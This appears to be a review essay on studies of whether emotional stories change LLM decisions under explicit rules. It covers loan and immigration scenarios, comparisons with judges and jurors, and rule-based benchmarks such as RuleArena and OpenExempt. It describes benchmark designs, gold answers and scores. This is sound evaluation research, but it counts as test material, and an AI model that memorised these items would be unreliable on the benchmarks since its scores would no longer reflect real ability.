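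Stories made almost no difference in two of three scenarios with borderline facts. In the third, a late-work appeal that depends on what counts as "substantial progress", the drift was +8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. Llama-3-8B (+50.0 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (+36.8) account for this drift, and the other six models must have moved slightly the other way on average.

Chun and Elkins treat this as a lead to follow up, since one large result among many comparisons may be luck. That caution is reasonable for the average, but a drift of 50 points is harder to dismiss because, by their calculation, 20 runs per version are enough to detect a difference of 44 points. Stories may well have more influence where a rule leaves room for judgement. But such a case has no single gold answer, so a model that favours the student has not clearly broken a rule.

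### Showing that an effect is negligible

An interval that includes zero means only that an experiment did not detect an effect, and a small experiment can easily miss a large one. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect they are willing to treat as zero. In the standard procedure, which Singh describes, the researcher declares the margin in advance, calculates a 90% interval for the difference, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

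Chun and Elkins chose a margin of 3 percentage points in either direction. Their summary table has twelve experiments, each represented by its hardest condition:

| Experiment | Drift | 95% interval | Wholly within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 | yes |
| Temperature 0, six models | −0.1 | −2.3 to +2.1 | yes |
| Added instruction to approve regardless | −0.3 | −2.9 to +2.4 | yes |
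| Shorter reply format | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 | no |
| Reply in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 | no |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 | no |
| Stronger stories written by a model | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 | no |
| Story among the facts, no exclusion rules | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 | no |
| Ambiguous criteria | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 | no |
| Unusual thresholds | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 | no |
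| Reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 | no |
| Model without instruction training | −2.1 | −17.6 to +13.9 | no |

Only three of the twelve intervals lie entirely within the margin. The accompanying text gives the count as eight of ten, and it repeatedly describes a result as within the margin when only the central estimate is. The table uses 95% intervals, which are somewhat stricter than the usual 90% ones, but by a rough conversion, using 90% intervals would add only the shorter reply format to the three. The third experiment that passes is also a special case, because its main finding was that most of the models disregarded the rules when directly instructed to, and no story had that effect.

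The other nine results are inconclusive, so they are not evidence that stories work. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users, labels such results "unresolved, not confirmed null". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that the data support. Using the 95% intervals, that would be 1.7 points for the main experiment and 5.8 points for the version with the story among the facts and no exclusion rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin worked out afterwards only rules out larger effects. It does not establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that an effect of that size would be harmless.

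The choice of 3 points also needs a reason. Chun and Elkins cite a regulator's threshold of 4 to 5 points for differences in loan approval, disagreement of about 5% between triage nurses, and grade-rounding bands of 2 to 3%, but they give no reference for any of these figures. Disagreement between nurses is a poor guide to how much a story should be allowed to change decisions, because it could be random while the effect of a story is systematic. For a lender with 10,000 applications, a drift of 3 points means a net change of 300 decisions, and lenders might disagree about whether that is acceptable.

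The data could probably support sharper conclusions than the table does. The interval for the main experiment is almost as wide as the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, which rests on about an eighth of the replies. It is the width we would get by treating all the replies as unrelated, ignoring that they come in matched pairs. In Singh's method for matched pairs, the uncertainty depends on the flip rate *r*, and the standard error of the drift is roughly √(*r* / *n*). With a flip rate of 2.9% and 6,734 pairs, this is 0.2 points, so the interval shrinks to about −0.7 to +0.1. One of the statistical models in the paper gives the same range. (Both calculations describe these nine scenarios. Repeated runs tell us little about a tenth.)

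The same method gives the number of pairs needed to confirm equivalence. For a margin *m* and an 80% chance of success when the true drift is zero,

*n* = (2.49 / *m*)² × *r*.

At a flip rate of 2.9%, a margin of 3 points requires only about 200 pairs, and a margin of 1 point about 1,800. Most of the larger ablations had well over 1,000 pairs per condition, so a new analysis of the saved replies might settle whether they had an effect, though not necessarily in favour of "no effect". If the version with the story among the facts and no exclusion rules had the same low flip rate, its drift of +2.4 points would have an interval of roughly +1.5 to +3.3, which excludes zero and extends past the 3-point margin.

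The paper's other main argument rests on a Bayes factor of 18.7, which means that the data are 18.7 times as probable if stories have no effect as they are if stories have effects of the size reported for people. But the factor rises from 6.2 to 62.5 as the assumed typical effect becomes ten times larger. Comparing no effect with a very large one provides little evidence about whether there is a drift of 2 points.

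### Five immigration rules

After comments from reviewers, Chun and Elkins added five immigration scenarios. They looked for exact thresholds and a basis in real regulations, and avoided rules with many waivers. The five they kept concern a sponsor's income, the 365-day deadline for asylum claims, the 913 days of physical presence required for citizenship, a registration window for temporary protection, and the wage for a skilled-worker visa.

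The drift was +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1. Unlike in the main experiment, the interval excludes zero, but it lies well inside the margin. The asylum scenario, whose stories of torture and persecution were the most extreme in the study, had a drift of exactly zero. The physical-presence scenario had the largest drift, at +2.1 points.

The average is misleading, however, because nearly the whole effect comes from Llama-3-8B, which drifted by +6.1 points. Its interval, from +3.2 to +8.7, lies entirely outside the margin. Six of the eight models had no drift. An institution uses one model, so the equivalence test should apply to each model separately.

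Llama-3-8B gave the correct decision in only 45.4% of the evidence-changed controls and Mistral-7B in 40.5%, while three models scored 100%. Mistral-7B often failed to respond even to relevant facts, so its drift of −0.2 points is weak evidence of robustness. The result for the wage rule contains an obvious mistake, because the estimated drift of +0.3 points falls outside its interval of −0.6 to 0.0.

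### Problems with the texts and the data

The neutral control texts should be irrelevant to the case, but the examples printed in the paper are not. The most polished one contains thanks to the reader, praise for consistent policies and a request for a decision "strictly according to the admissible information and applicable rules". At 64 words, it is 29% shorter than the matching emotional text, which has 90, although the stated limit on the difference was 10%. Elsewhere, Chun and Elkins describe the neutral texts as weather reports and baseball scores, so the models may have received texts other than the printed examples.

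If the models did receive the printed text, the experiment compared an emotional plea with a reminder to follow the rules. In the six unfavourable scenarios, where the correct decision is DENY, the reminder should make wrong approvals rarer and so make the story look more influential than it is. The reminder is therefore unlikely to have hidden an effect in those scenarios. In the three favourable ones, it could raise correct approvals and push the drift down, which might offset a small effect from the other scenarios in the average.

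Missing replies can also create drift. Suppose a model decides all nine scenarios correctly in 20 runs each, so that it approves 60 of 180 times, or 33.3%, under both versions. If the 20 neutral replies to one DENY scenario are invalid, the neutral approval rate becomes 60 of 160, or 37.5%. The drift is then −4.2 points, even though the story changed no decisions. Something like this happened with the two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their drift was zero in every scenario, yet DeepSeek R1 had an overall drift of −3.3 points. Averaging the drift of the individual scenarios would avoid the problem.

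Mistral-7B's drift of −2.6 points may have the same cause, since the model lost 63 more neutral replies than emotional ones. Chun and Elkins calculate that this imbalance could shift the result by up to 5.8 points, and they call the finding only suggestive. Their counts are also inconsistent. One table divides all 16,564 valid replies between the emotional and neutral versions, while the drift table contains 14,618, the same total minus the 1,946 evidence-changed replies.

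The strangest result comes from a pilot that used 27 stronger stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some were more emotional, some hinted at evidence and some appealed to authority. The drift was only +0.6 points, but the flip rate was 43.2%. In principle, flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as in the example with ten applicants. But then models that flipped in 2.9% of pairs in the main experiment would have become far less consistent on the same nine clear cases, and equally so in both directions.

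A mistake in matching the pairs seems more likely. If about 34% of replies are approvals, as in the study's other experiments, two replies picked at random from different scenarios will differ 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 45% of the time. That is close to the 43.2% flip rate, so the analysis may have paired replies to different cases. Such a mistake would not affect the drift, which does not depend on the pairing. The flip rate can't be relied on until someone checks it against the saved replies.

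### Newer models and other kinds of text

The main experiment dates from February 2026, and newer versions have replaced most of the commercial models in it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *The Follow-Up Effect*. They wrote 130 requests, such as refund requests and insurance claims, that each met all but one of the written criteria. Each request came with a note from the customer, which the prompt labelled as unverified. The neutral note contained only an irrelevant detail, that the customer had filled in the form at a kitchen table.

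Yao and colleagues tested five models, four of them with reasoning both on and off. Compared with the neutral note, an emotional note changed the rate of wrong approvals by between −0.8 and +2.6 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In a control that changed the evidence so that the verified records confirmed the missing item, the models approved 86% to 100% of the requests. In another experiment, the customer sent an emotional appeal after the model had denied the request, and fewer than 1% of these appeals succeeded.

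This experiment supports the same conclusion with newer models and many more cases. It is not an exact replication, because the cases, notes and prompt are all different, and Yao and colleagues did not set an equivalence margin for the emotional notes. Low drift also does not mean that a model is accurate. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly approved 14.4% of the requests with the neutral note and almost the same share with the emotional note. Unverified factual claims did affect decisions, as several models accepted a customer's word that the missing requirement was met.

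Emotional text seems to matter more when there are no binding rules. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) examined six commercial models advising users who were considering a premature decision. When the user expressed distress, the models' average endorsement of the decision rose from 27.9 to 41.8 on one grader's scale. In the moral dilemmas of Blandfort and colleagues, short cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 points on average. Only one of the seven types of cue was emotional, so the average does not measure the effect of emotion alone.

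Other kinds of text can change decisions even when the rules are explicit. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, each request came with three similar past cases, and the experimenters changed only the decisions recorded for them. Switching these from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. The requests were chosen because the model had decided them both ways, so there was more room for influence than in the mortgage case.

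The same study found no such pull in the larger Claude Opus 5.5. In one test, its average shift of −3.6 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the new labels raised its approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

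## Excluded information in human and model decisions

A drift of −0.1 points is easier to interpret next to a comparable figure for people. Chun and Elkins estimate that emotional stories affect models about a hundred times less than they affect people. Nobody has tested people on the nine scenarios, so the estimate relies on older experiments with jurors and other volunteers. Those experiments show that people find it hard to disregard information they should ignore, but they can't support a ratio of a hundred. Two experiments in which judges and models decided the same cases provide better evidence.

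### Jurors told to disregard evidence

In a typical experiment, mock jurors read about a trial, and some also learn of inadmissible evidence that the judge instructs them to disregard. The admissible evidence is the same for everyone, so a difference in verdicts shows how far the instruction failed. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that jurors who hear such evidence are generally more likely to convict than jurors who don't.

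In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 175 hypothesis tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. The lending rule F4 includes no such explanation, so people might find it harder to follow than a rule that includes one.

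Unlike the hardship stories, inadmissible evidence can also be relevant to the question being decided. An illegally recorded confession is real information about guilt, so a juror who cannot put it aside is at least using something relevant. The unverified factual claims that swayed several models in experiments by Yao and colleagues are closer to this kind of evidence, so models may share some of the jurors' difficulty when the excluded text bears on the question.

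### Judges and a war crimes appeal

Judges have more practice than jurors at ignoring information, but they struggle too. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave judges hypothetical cases. Demands made in settlement talks, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history all influenced decisions, even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible. The judges did ignore information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer.

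Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether sympathy for a defendant affects judges' decisions. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case, in which a trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding an army's crimes. The legal question was whether a conviction required that the commander had directed the aid specifically at those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

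Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. (They released a first version of the study in January 2025.) Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students. The published comparisons between the groups imply that they upheld the conviction at these rates:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
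| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56% of the time. GPT-4o upheld them 84% and 90% of the time, respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction that could be due to chance. The students upheld both convictions 77% of the time. Precedent shifted GPT-4o's rate by 22 percentage points and the students' by 32 toward the outcome it supported, but had no clear effect on the judges' rate.

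The judges' percentages come from only eight reversals, six of them by the ten judges who had the sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. Spamann and Klöhn also found that three of the judges who reversed had written reasons for upholding the conviction, so some reversals may have been slips. Using a regression, Posner and Saran estimate the effect of sympathy on the judges at 35 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 61.

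The comparison is also imperfectly matched. The judges had the full trial judgment and precedent and about an hour to decide, while GPT-4o worked from summaries because the originals exceeded its input limit. The defendant's character may also be relevant. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its explanations often acknowledged the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. Low drift therefore may not show that a model is following an exclusion rule, because the model might ignore the same story even when asked to consider it.

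### Judges and a car accident

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the comparison using GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann (2024) had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court assesses the damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

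In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others the judge sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived, and they always placed the accident in the other state. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, for example, by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

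GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the parties' home state, which is the expected answer in South Dakota but the wrong one in Wyoming.

Sympathy had no effect on GPT-5. Its effect on the judges is unclear, although Posner and Saran report that it did not sway them. In their regression, the judges applied the cap about 21 percentage points more often when the sympathetic party was the defendant, whom the cap protects. The 95% interval runs from −9 to +52, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one as large as the 35 points from the war crimes case.

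The judges' score of 52% probably also overstates how often they erred. Averaged over the versions for each state, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer, since it lists several relevant connections and the case materials permit exceptions. If they are right, half of the scenarios have no single correct answer, and some of the answers counted as errors were legitimate judgements.

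### Are models a hundred times less affected?

Chun and Elkins make their comparison with Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

The paper calculates an *h* of 0.003 for the models and cites a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for people. The low end of the human range is 100 times the models' value.

Most sources for the human range did not test whether people can ignore excluded information. Two are meta-analyses of framing experiments, and a third is a framing experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. In a typical framing experiment, people choose between the same options described in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. No rule tells them to ignore any information, and there may be no correct choice. The only source on excluded information is by Steblay and colleagues. Chun and Elkins convert its results to an *h* of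 0.30 to 0.45, but they list the underlying statistic only as "varied", so readers can't check the conversion.

The estimated drift for the models is also too uncertain to divide by. Its published interval extends to −1.7 points, which is an *h* of about 0.036 at the study's approval rates. An effect of 0.3 would be only eight times as large. If the true drift is zero, the ratio is infinite. In the war crimes case, *h* is about 0.92 for the judges and 0.18 for GPT-4o, in opposite directions, and that ratio of five is no more reliable than the others. Differences in percentage points, with their intervals, would be more informative than any of these ratios.

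A bigger problem is that the human tasks were less clear-cut. A juror has no formula for judging whether the evidence proves guilt. An underwriter who sees a score of 672 and a threshold of 680 has almost nothing to weigh, and might deny the loan every time, however moving the story. Chun and Elkins reply that even if the human effect were only 0.2, models would be about 60 times less affected. But that assumes people would show an effect of this size on simple threshold checks, which nobody has tested. They acknowledge that a human study on identical scenarios is the most important next step.

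### Race and other personal attributes

Lenders and employers must also disregard certain facts about an applicant, such as race and sex. Such a fact may be only one word in a file and have no emotional appeal, so a model that ignores hardship stories could still be biased by it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan application data. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially when the credit score was low or the loan was risky. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

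So those models did not ignore race by default, but a short instruction made a large difference. The models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones. The task also left more to the models' judgement than the mortgage scenario does. Under rules F1 to F3, the applicant with a score of 672 gets DENY whatever their race, so a biased model could still score perfectly. A better test would include a decision the rules leave open, such as the interest rate, and check whether it changes with the applicant's race or sex.

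### How to run a matched human study

The participants should be people who do the job, such as underwriters and triage nurses, because the judges and the students differed so much in the war crimes case. They would read the same rules and files as the models and choose from the same set of decisions. Each participant should see each scenario only once, with either the story or the neutral text, since anyone who saw both would probably guess the purpose of the study.

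The study also needs the evidence-changed controls, and a version in which the rules let hardship count would be useful. If participants approve just as often when the story is excluded as when it counts, the exclusion rule is not affecting their decisions. People other than the participants should first rate how moving the stories are, which Chun and Elkins did not have done.

Such a study need not be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *h*, each version needs roughly 15.7 / *h*² independent decisions, or about 175 for *h* = 0.3 and 390 for *h* = 0.2. If each person decides several cases, the study needs somewhat more decisions in total, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Detecting a human effect as small as the models' would take far more people.

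A cheaper approach is to give models an experiment that has already been run on people. Sun, Zappala and colleagues did this with a mock-jury study that varied the defendant's race and social status. A model may have memorized a published case from its training data, so Liu (2026) altered the wording of existing cases for a study of bias in sentencing.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as doing better than people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges and three models sentenced the defendants in the same two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied less, but consistent sentences can still be wrong. The study had no correct sentence to compare against, so it used the judges' average as its benchmark. The mortgage scenario avoids this problem because its rules determine the correct answer. However, answers from many people vary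 partly because the people differ from one another, so a model whose repeated runs vary less is not necessarily more consistent than an individual underwriter.

### Strictness and discretion

Even a well-matched study would not settle whether ignoring a person's story is good. Posner and Saran's main argument for discretion comes from the car accident case. The judges applied the damages cap in 31% of cases, although applying it was the expected answer in 46%. They may have done so because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured passenger full compensation. That concern differs from sympathy for a likeable person, because even an unpleasant victim may deserve full damages. It is also a respectable legal view, as fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

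Posner made a similar point in a 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Law students also tend to apply the law rigidly, and Posner asked whether the audience would want them as judges. On this view, experienced judges can tell when a rule would give a bad result, and the models' perfect scores show only that they lack this skill.

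Some judges support the opposing view. In a 2025 exchange with Rapoport, Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, said of cases in which the law compels a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She might add a footnote explaining the problem or urge the higher court to reconsider. This keeps the decision predictable and lets others answer the objection.

The judges in the war crimes case were less open, since none of them mentioned sympathy in their explanations, and a losing party cannot challenge an unstated reason. Unstated reasons can also include prejudice as well as compassion. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so we can't be sure that the judges were responding to remorse and not to nationality.

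The case for strictness seems stronger for a loan under F4, because the lender has decided in advance that hardship does not count, and applicants who write badly should not lose out to those who write well. The case is weaker for offices whose purpose includes responding to individual need, such as those that arrange accommodations for disabled people. Their rules should state which circumstances the official must consider, and a model that disregards those circumstances is breaking the rules. A benchmark could test this by pairing the mortgage scenario with one in which the lender must offer a payment deferral to any borrower who documents a recent job loss.

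## Correct answers computed by a program

When written rules settle every case, a program can apply them and supply the gold answers. The authors then have one program to check instead of thousands of separate answers, and they can produce new cases whenever they need them. The method has five steps:

1. Write the rules as code or in a logic language.
2. Generate the facts of each case, at random or by design.
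3. Run the program on the facts to get the gold answer.
4. Turn the facts into prose.
5. Check that the prose still contains everything the program used.

### Generating loan cases

The loan rules take a few lines of pseudocode, and a few more lines generate cases close to each threshold:

```
decide(score, debt_ratio, income, w2):
    F1 = score > 680
    F2 = debt_ratio <= 40
    F3 = 100 * abs(income - w2) <= 5 * w2
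    if F1 and F2 and F3: return APPROVE
    otherwise: return DENY

base = {score: 720, debt_ratio: 35, income: 60000, w2: 60000}

for each change in [score: 679, 680, 681;
                    debt_ratio: 39.9, 40, 40.1;
                    income: 62999, 63000, 63001]:
    facts = base with that one change
    gold  = decide(facts)
    text  = write_up(facts)
    save(text, gold)
```

As in the decision table, the hardship rule F4 has no place of its own. The loop starts from an applicant who clearly qualifies and changes one fact at a time, which gives nine cases:

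| Fact changed | Just below | At the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 679: DENY | 680: DENY | 681: APPROVE |
| Debt ratio | 39.9%: APPROVE | 40%: APPROVE | 40.1%: DENY |
| Reported income, with a W-2 of $60,000 | $62,999: APPROVE | $63,000: APPROVE | $63,001: DENY |

The cases at the exact threshold catch a model that confuses "above 680" with "at least 680". Random cases would rarely reveal that mistake. If a generator picks scores evenly between 600 and 800, only about one applicant in 200 has a score of exactly 680.

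Writing the rules as code also requires settling vague wording. For example, line F3 measures the 5% against the W-2 figure, not the reported one, so the prompt must specify the W-2 figure too.

The last two steps are easy to get wrong. If the prose template rounds the debt ratio to a whole number, the applicant at 40.1% appears in the prompt with a ratio of 40%, and the stored answer, DENY, is wrong for that prompt. To catch such errors, a person or a separate program can extract the four inputs from the prose alone and compare them with the originals. Comparing only the decisions would miss a wrong figure that doesn't change the decision.

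### Where the rules and answers come from

Holzenberger and colleagues used this method early on, writing a Prolog program by hand for SARA. Several later benchmarks apply it on a larger scale. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates bankruptcy cases to specification. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) supplies a Prolog program with every task.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the rules | Reply | Source of the gold answers |
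|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena | 816 problems | American Airlines fees, US tax forms, NBA agreements | An amount, or whether a trade is allowed | Scripts for 600 problems, annotators for 216 |
| OpenExempt | 9,765 tasks | Federal bankruptcy law and the laws of five states | Applicable laws, amounts or a full plan | Expert labels and a solver |
| DeonticBench | 6,232 tasks | US tax, housing and immigration law, airline fees | An amount or one of two answers | Earlier datasets and official decisions |
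| StreamDecisionBench | 480 moments in 8 scenarios | Rules written for the benchmark | Two to five choices that form one decision | A program that applies the rules |

For RuleArena, Zhou and colleagues wrote scripts for the airline and tax rules and ran them on randomly generated passengers and taxpayers. Basketball trades involve too many kinds of transaction for this, so people who know the league's rules wrote those cases and their answers.

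OpenExempt is closest to the five steps. A person who files for bankruptcy in the United States may keep some property under legal exemptions, such as up to $4,450 of a car's value. A lawyer advising them works out which state's laws apply based on where they have lived, which exemptions cover each item, and how to divide the exemptions to protect as much as possible. Servantez and colleagues had experts label more than 500 items of property and encode the exemption laws. A solver then searches the legally valid ways of dividing the exemptions. Because several plans may be equally good, the grader accepts any legal plan that protects as much as the best one.

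Language models proposed different phrasings for the prose, and a legal professional screened them before they became templates. The team did not let a model write each case freely, because models often change a fact or add an ambiguity without anyone noticing.

For most of DeonticBench, the gold answers existed before the programs. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the Prolog programs as worked solutions to the tasks, and Dou and colleagues kept a program only if it ran cleanly and its output matched the gold answer.

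This matters most for the 242 immigration appeals, whose gold answers are the decisions of a US government appeals office. Half of these appeals succeeded, compared with about 20% of the 6,483 cases from which Dou and colleagues drew them. An appeal counts as successful even if the office only sent it back for a new decision. GPT-5-mini summarised the facts of each case without the office's analysis, and people revised the summaries. No program computed the answers from these summaries, and if a summary leaves out a fact that the office relied on, the case becomes underdetermined.

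### What makes the cases difficult

RuleArena has three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels add bags, tax forms or trades. In the original tests from 2024, o1-preview was the best model. With one worked example, it solved 68% of the easiest tax problems and 24% of the hardest. The other five models solved none of the hardest ones.

Those failures came from a few mistakes in long calculations. On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o used 89% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 98% of those it used, but all its final answers were wrong. One error makes the whole return wrong, so if a return takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole return right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

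Dou and colleagues later tested newer models on 80 hard problems from the airline set, asking for a Prolog program instead of a direct answer. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, got 26% right without worked examples and 96% with them. The examples probably did more than teach the model Prolog. They can also show which interpretation the benchmark uses where the airline's policy is ambiguous, such as which bag travels free when a passenger has several.

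On 35 hard tax calculations, by contrast, no model in the study scored above 46%. On 28 hard immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 71.5 (uncertainty interval about 55 to 88), on a scale where guessing gives about 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 when it answered directly and 63 when it wrote a program. The 7.2 is far below guessing, possibly because unusable replies count as wrong.

The hard sets are also a biased basis for ranking models. Dou and colleagues found hard cases by running o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looking for failures. GPT-5.1, which was not used in the selection, mostly outscored GPT-5.2. They take this as a sign that stronger general reasoning does not carry over to the benchmark, but the gap may be partly due to the selection, which favoured cases that GPT-5.2 had failed.

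A generator can vary one source of difficulty at a time, and Servantez and colleagues used this to test 13 models. The number of past homes had a large effect. When the debtor had lived in one place, GPT-5 always identified the right laws. With five homes, its F1 score, which penalises both missing laws and wrongly included ones, fell from 1.00 to 0.67. The number of items to protect had much less effect on GPT-5's results. Its score for the best plan fell by 0.03 as the items rose from two to eight.

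Irrelevant facts lowered scores the most. One case, for example, mentions a savings account that is in the debtor's name but belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. The published F1 scores for the best plan all fit the formula F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the share of cases solved. If the scores came from this formula, irrelevant facts cut the number of correct plans out of 100 from 73 to 36 for GPT-5 and from 78 to 8 for o3.

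The hardship stories in the mortgage experiment had almost no effect, but the prompt labelled them as inadmissible. In the bankruptcy cases, the model has to work out for itself that the nephew's account doesn't count. On the simpler task of matching property to exemptions, the same kinds of irrelevant facts made no real difference to GPT-5 or o3.

### Decisions that have to keep up

*StreamDecisionBench* adds time pressure. In one scenario, a customer is on hold, and the rules require the agent to return after four time steps. At the start of the hold, the agent remarks that the customer "has waited long enough already", but this remark does not count as a fact under the rules. The program's answer is to wait until the fourth step and then return. In the first run, the GPT models waited as required, while Jev, a fast commercial decision model, chose to return immediately.

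The application keeps using the last answer until a new one arrives, so a correct answer can be out of date by the time it takes effect. The benchmark therefore measures the share of time during which the decision in use is correct. Suppose a scenario lasts *T* seconds and has *K* stretches with the same correct decision throughout, and every reply takes *L* seconds. Even a model that never makes a mistake is then correct for only

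1 − *KL* / *T*

of the time, as long as each stretch lasts longer than *L*. A typical scenario has about 23 stretches in 120 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, took a median of 2.35 seconds to reply, which gives roughly 55%.

When new evidence arrived every two seconds, Astra had the correct decision in use 52% of the time, although it was right 99.9% of the time without time pressure. Jev was right only 62% of the time, but it replied in 0.23 seconds and so had the correct decision in use 60% of the time. When new evidence arrived every eight seconds, Astra's figure rose to 87.5% and Jev's to 62%. The best system combined a fast model from Perplexity with slower corrections from Astra, and averaged 69% over the whole range of speeds.

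A two-second delay is harmless for a mortgage, so only accuracy without time pressure matters. Astra has almost solved this benchmark by that measure. Most of the low scores on the other three benchmarks come from models that are now at least a year old.

### Misreading a rule or miscalculating

A wrong tax amount could mean that the model misread the rule, misread the taxpayer's facts or miscalculated. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, split the work to help separate these errors. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into a logic program and a form listing the facts the program needs. A weaker model then read each case and filled in the form without seeing the policy. A solver, which does not make arithmetic mistakes, computed the decision.

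In the mortgage case, the form would have fields for the credit score, debt ratio, reported income and W-2 figure. It would have no field for the hardship story, so the story could affect the decision only by causing the model to enter a wrong figure. Nair and colleagues tested something similar by rewording each case in six ways, including a frustrated tone and misleading context. When GPT-OSS 120B filled in the form, accuracy on the airline problems fell only from 100% to 98%.

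The study used RuleArena's three sets of rules and a set of workplace messages to classify as safe or unsafe. The largest and smallest of the four models got these shares right:

| | GPT-OSS 120B, direct answer | GPT-OSS 120B, with the program | Granite 8B, direct answer | Granite 8B, with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
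| Basketball trades | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace messages | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

All the models used the same logic program for a given policy, so we can trace some errors to their source. GPT-OSS scored 100% on the airline problems, so the program's output matched every gold answer. Granite's errors on those problems must therefore come from misread facts. For a flight from Wuhan to Portland, for example, Granite entered the route as "U.S.", so the program computed a total of $2,249 instead of $2,314.

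The tax result suggests a different problem, because all four models scored 31% overall and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different ability are unlikely to misread the same share of cases. More likely, the shared program misstates the tax rules, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. Errors in the gold answers explain little of the result, since Xiao and Cai found that one missing step in RuleArena's own tax program had changed only 27 of the 300 answers.

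The large gains over direct answers are harder to interpret. Nair and colleagues attribute them to separating reading from reasoning, but the program also gave the weaker models Opus 4.7's reading of the policy. The direct answers to airline problems averaged only 63 tokens (word fragments), which left little room for written calculation. A fairer comparison would have each model write its own translation of the policy and also let it work through the problem in writing.

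Dou and colleagues had each model write its own Prolog program, then classified the errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors were wrong rules. In tax calculations without worked examples, 52% were wrong facts, 35% wrong rules and 13% wrong calculations. In airline problems with examples, all the errors were wrong calculations. Because Prolog does the arithmetic, the wrong calculations come from faulty formulas or thresholds in the code, not from arithmetic mistakes.

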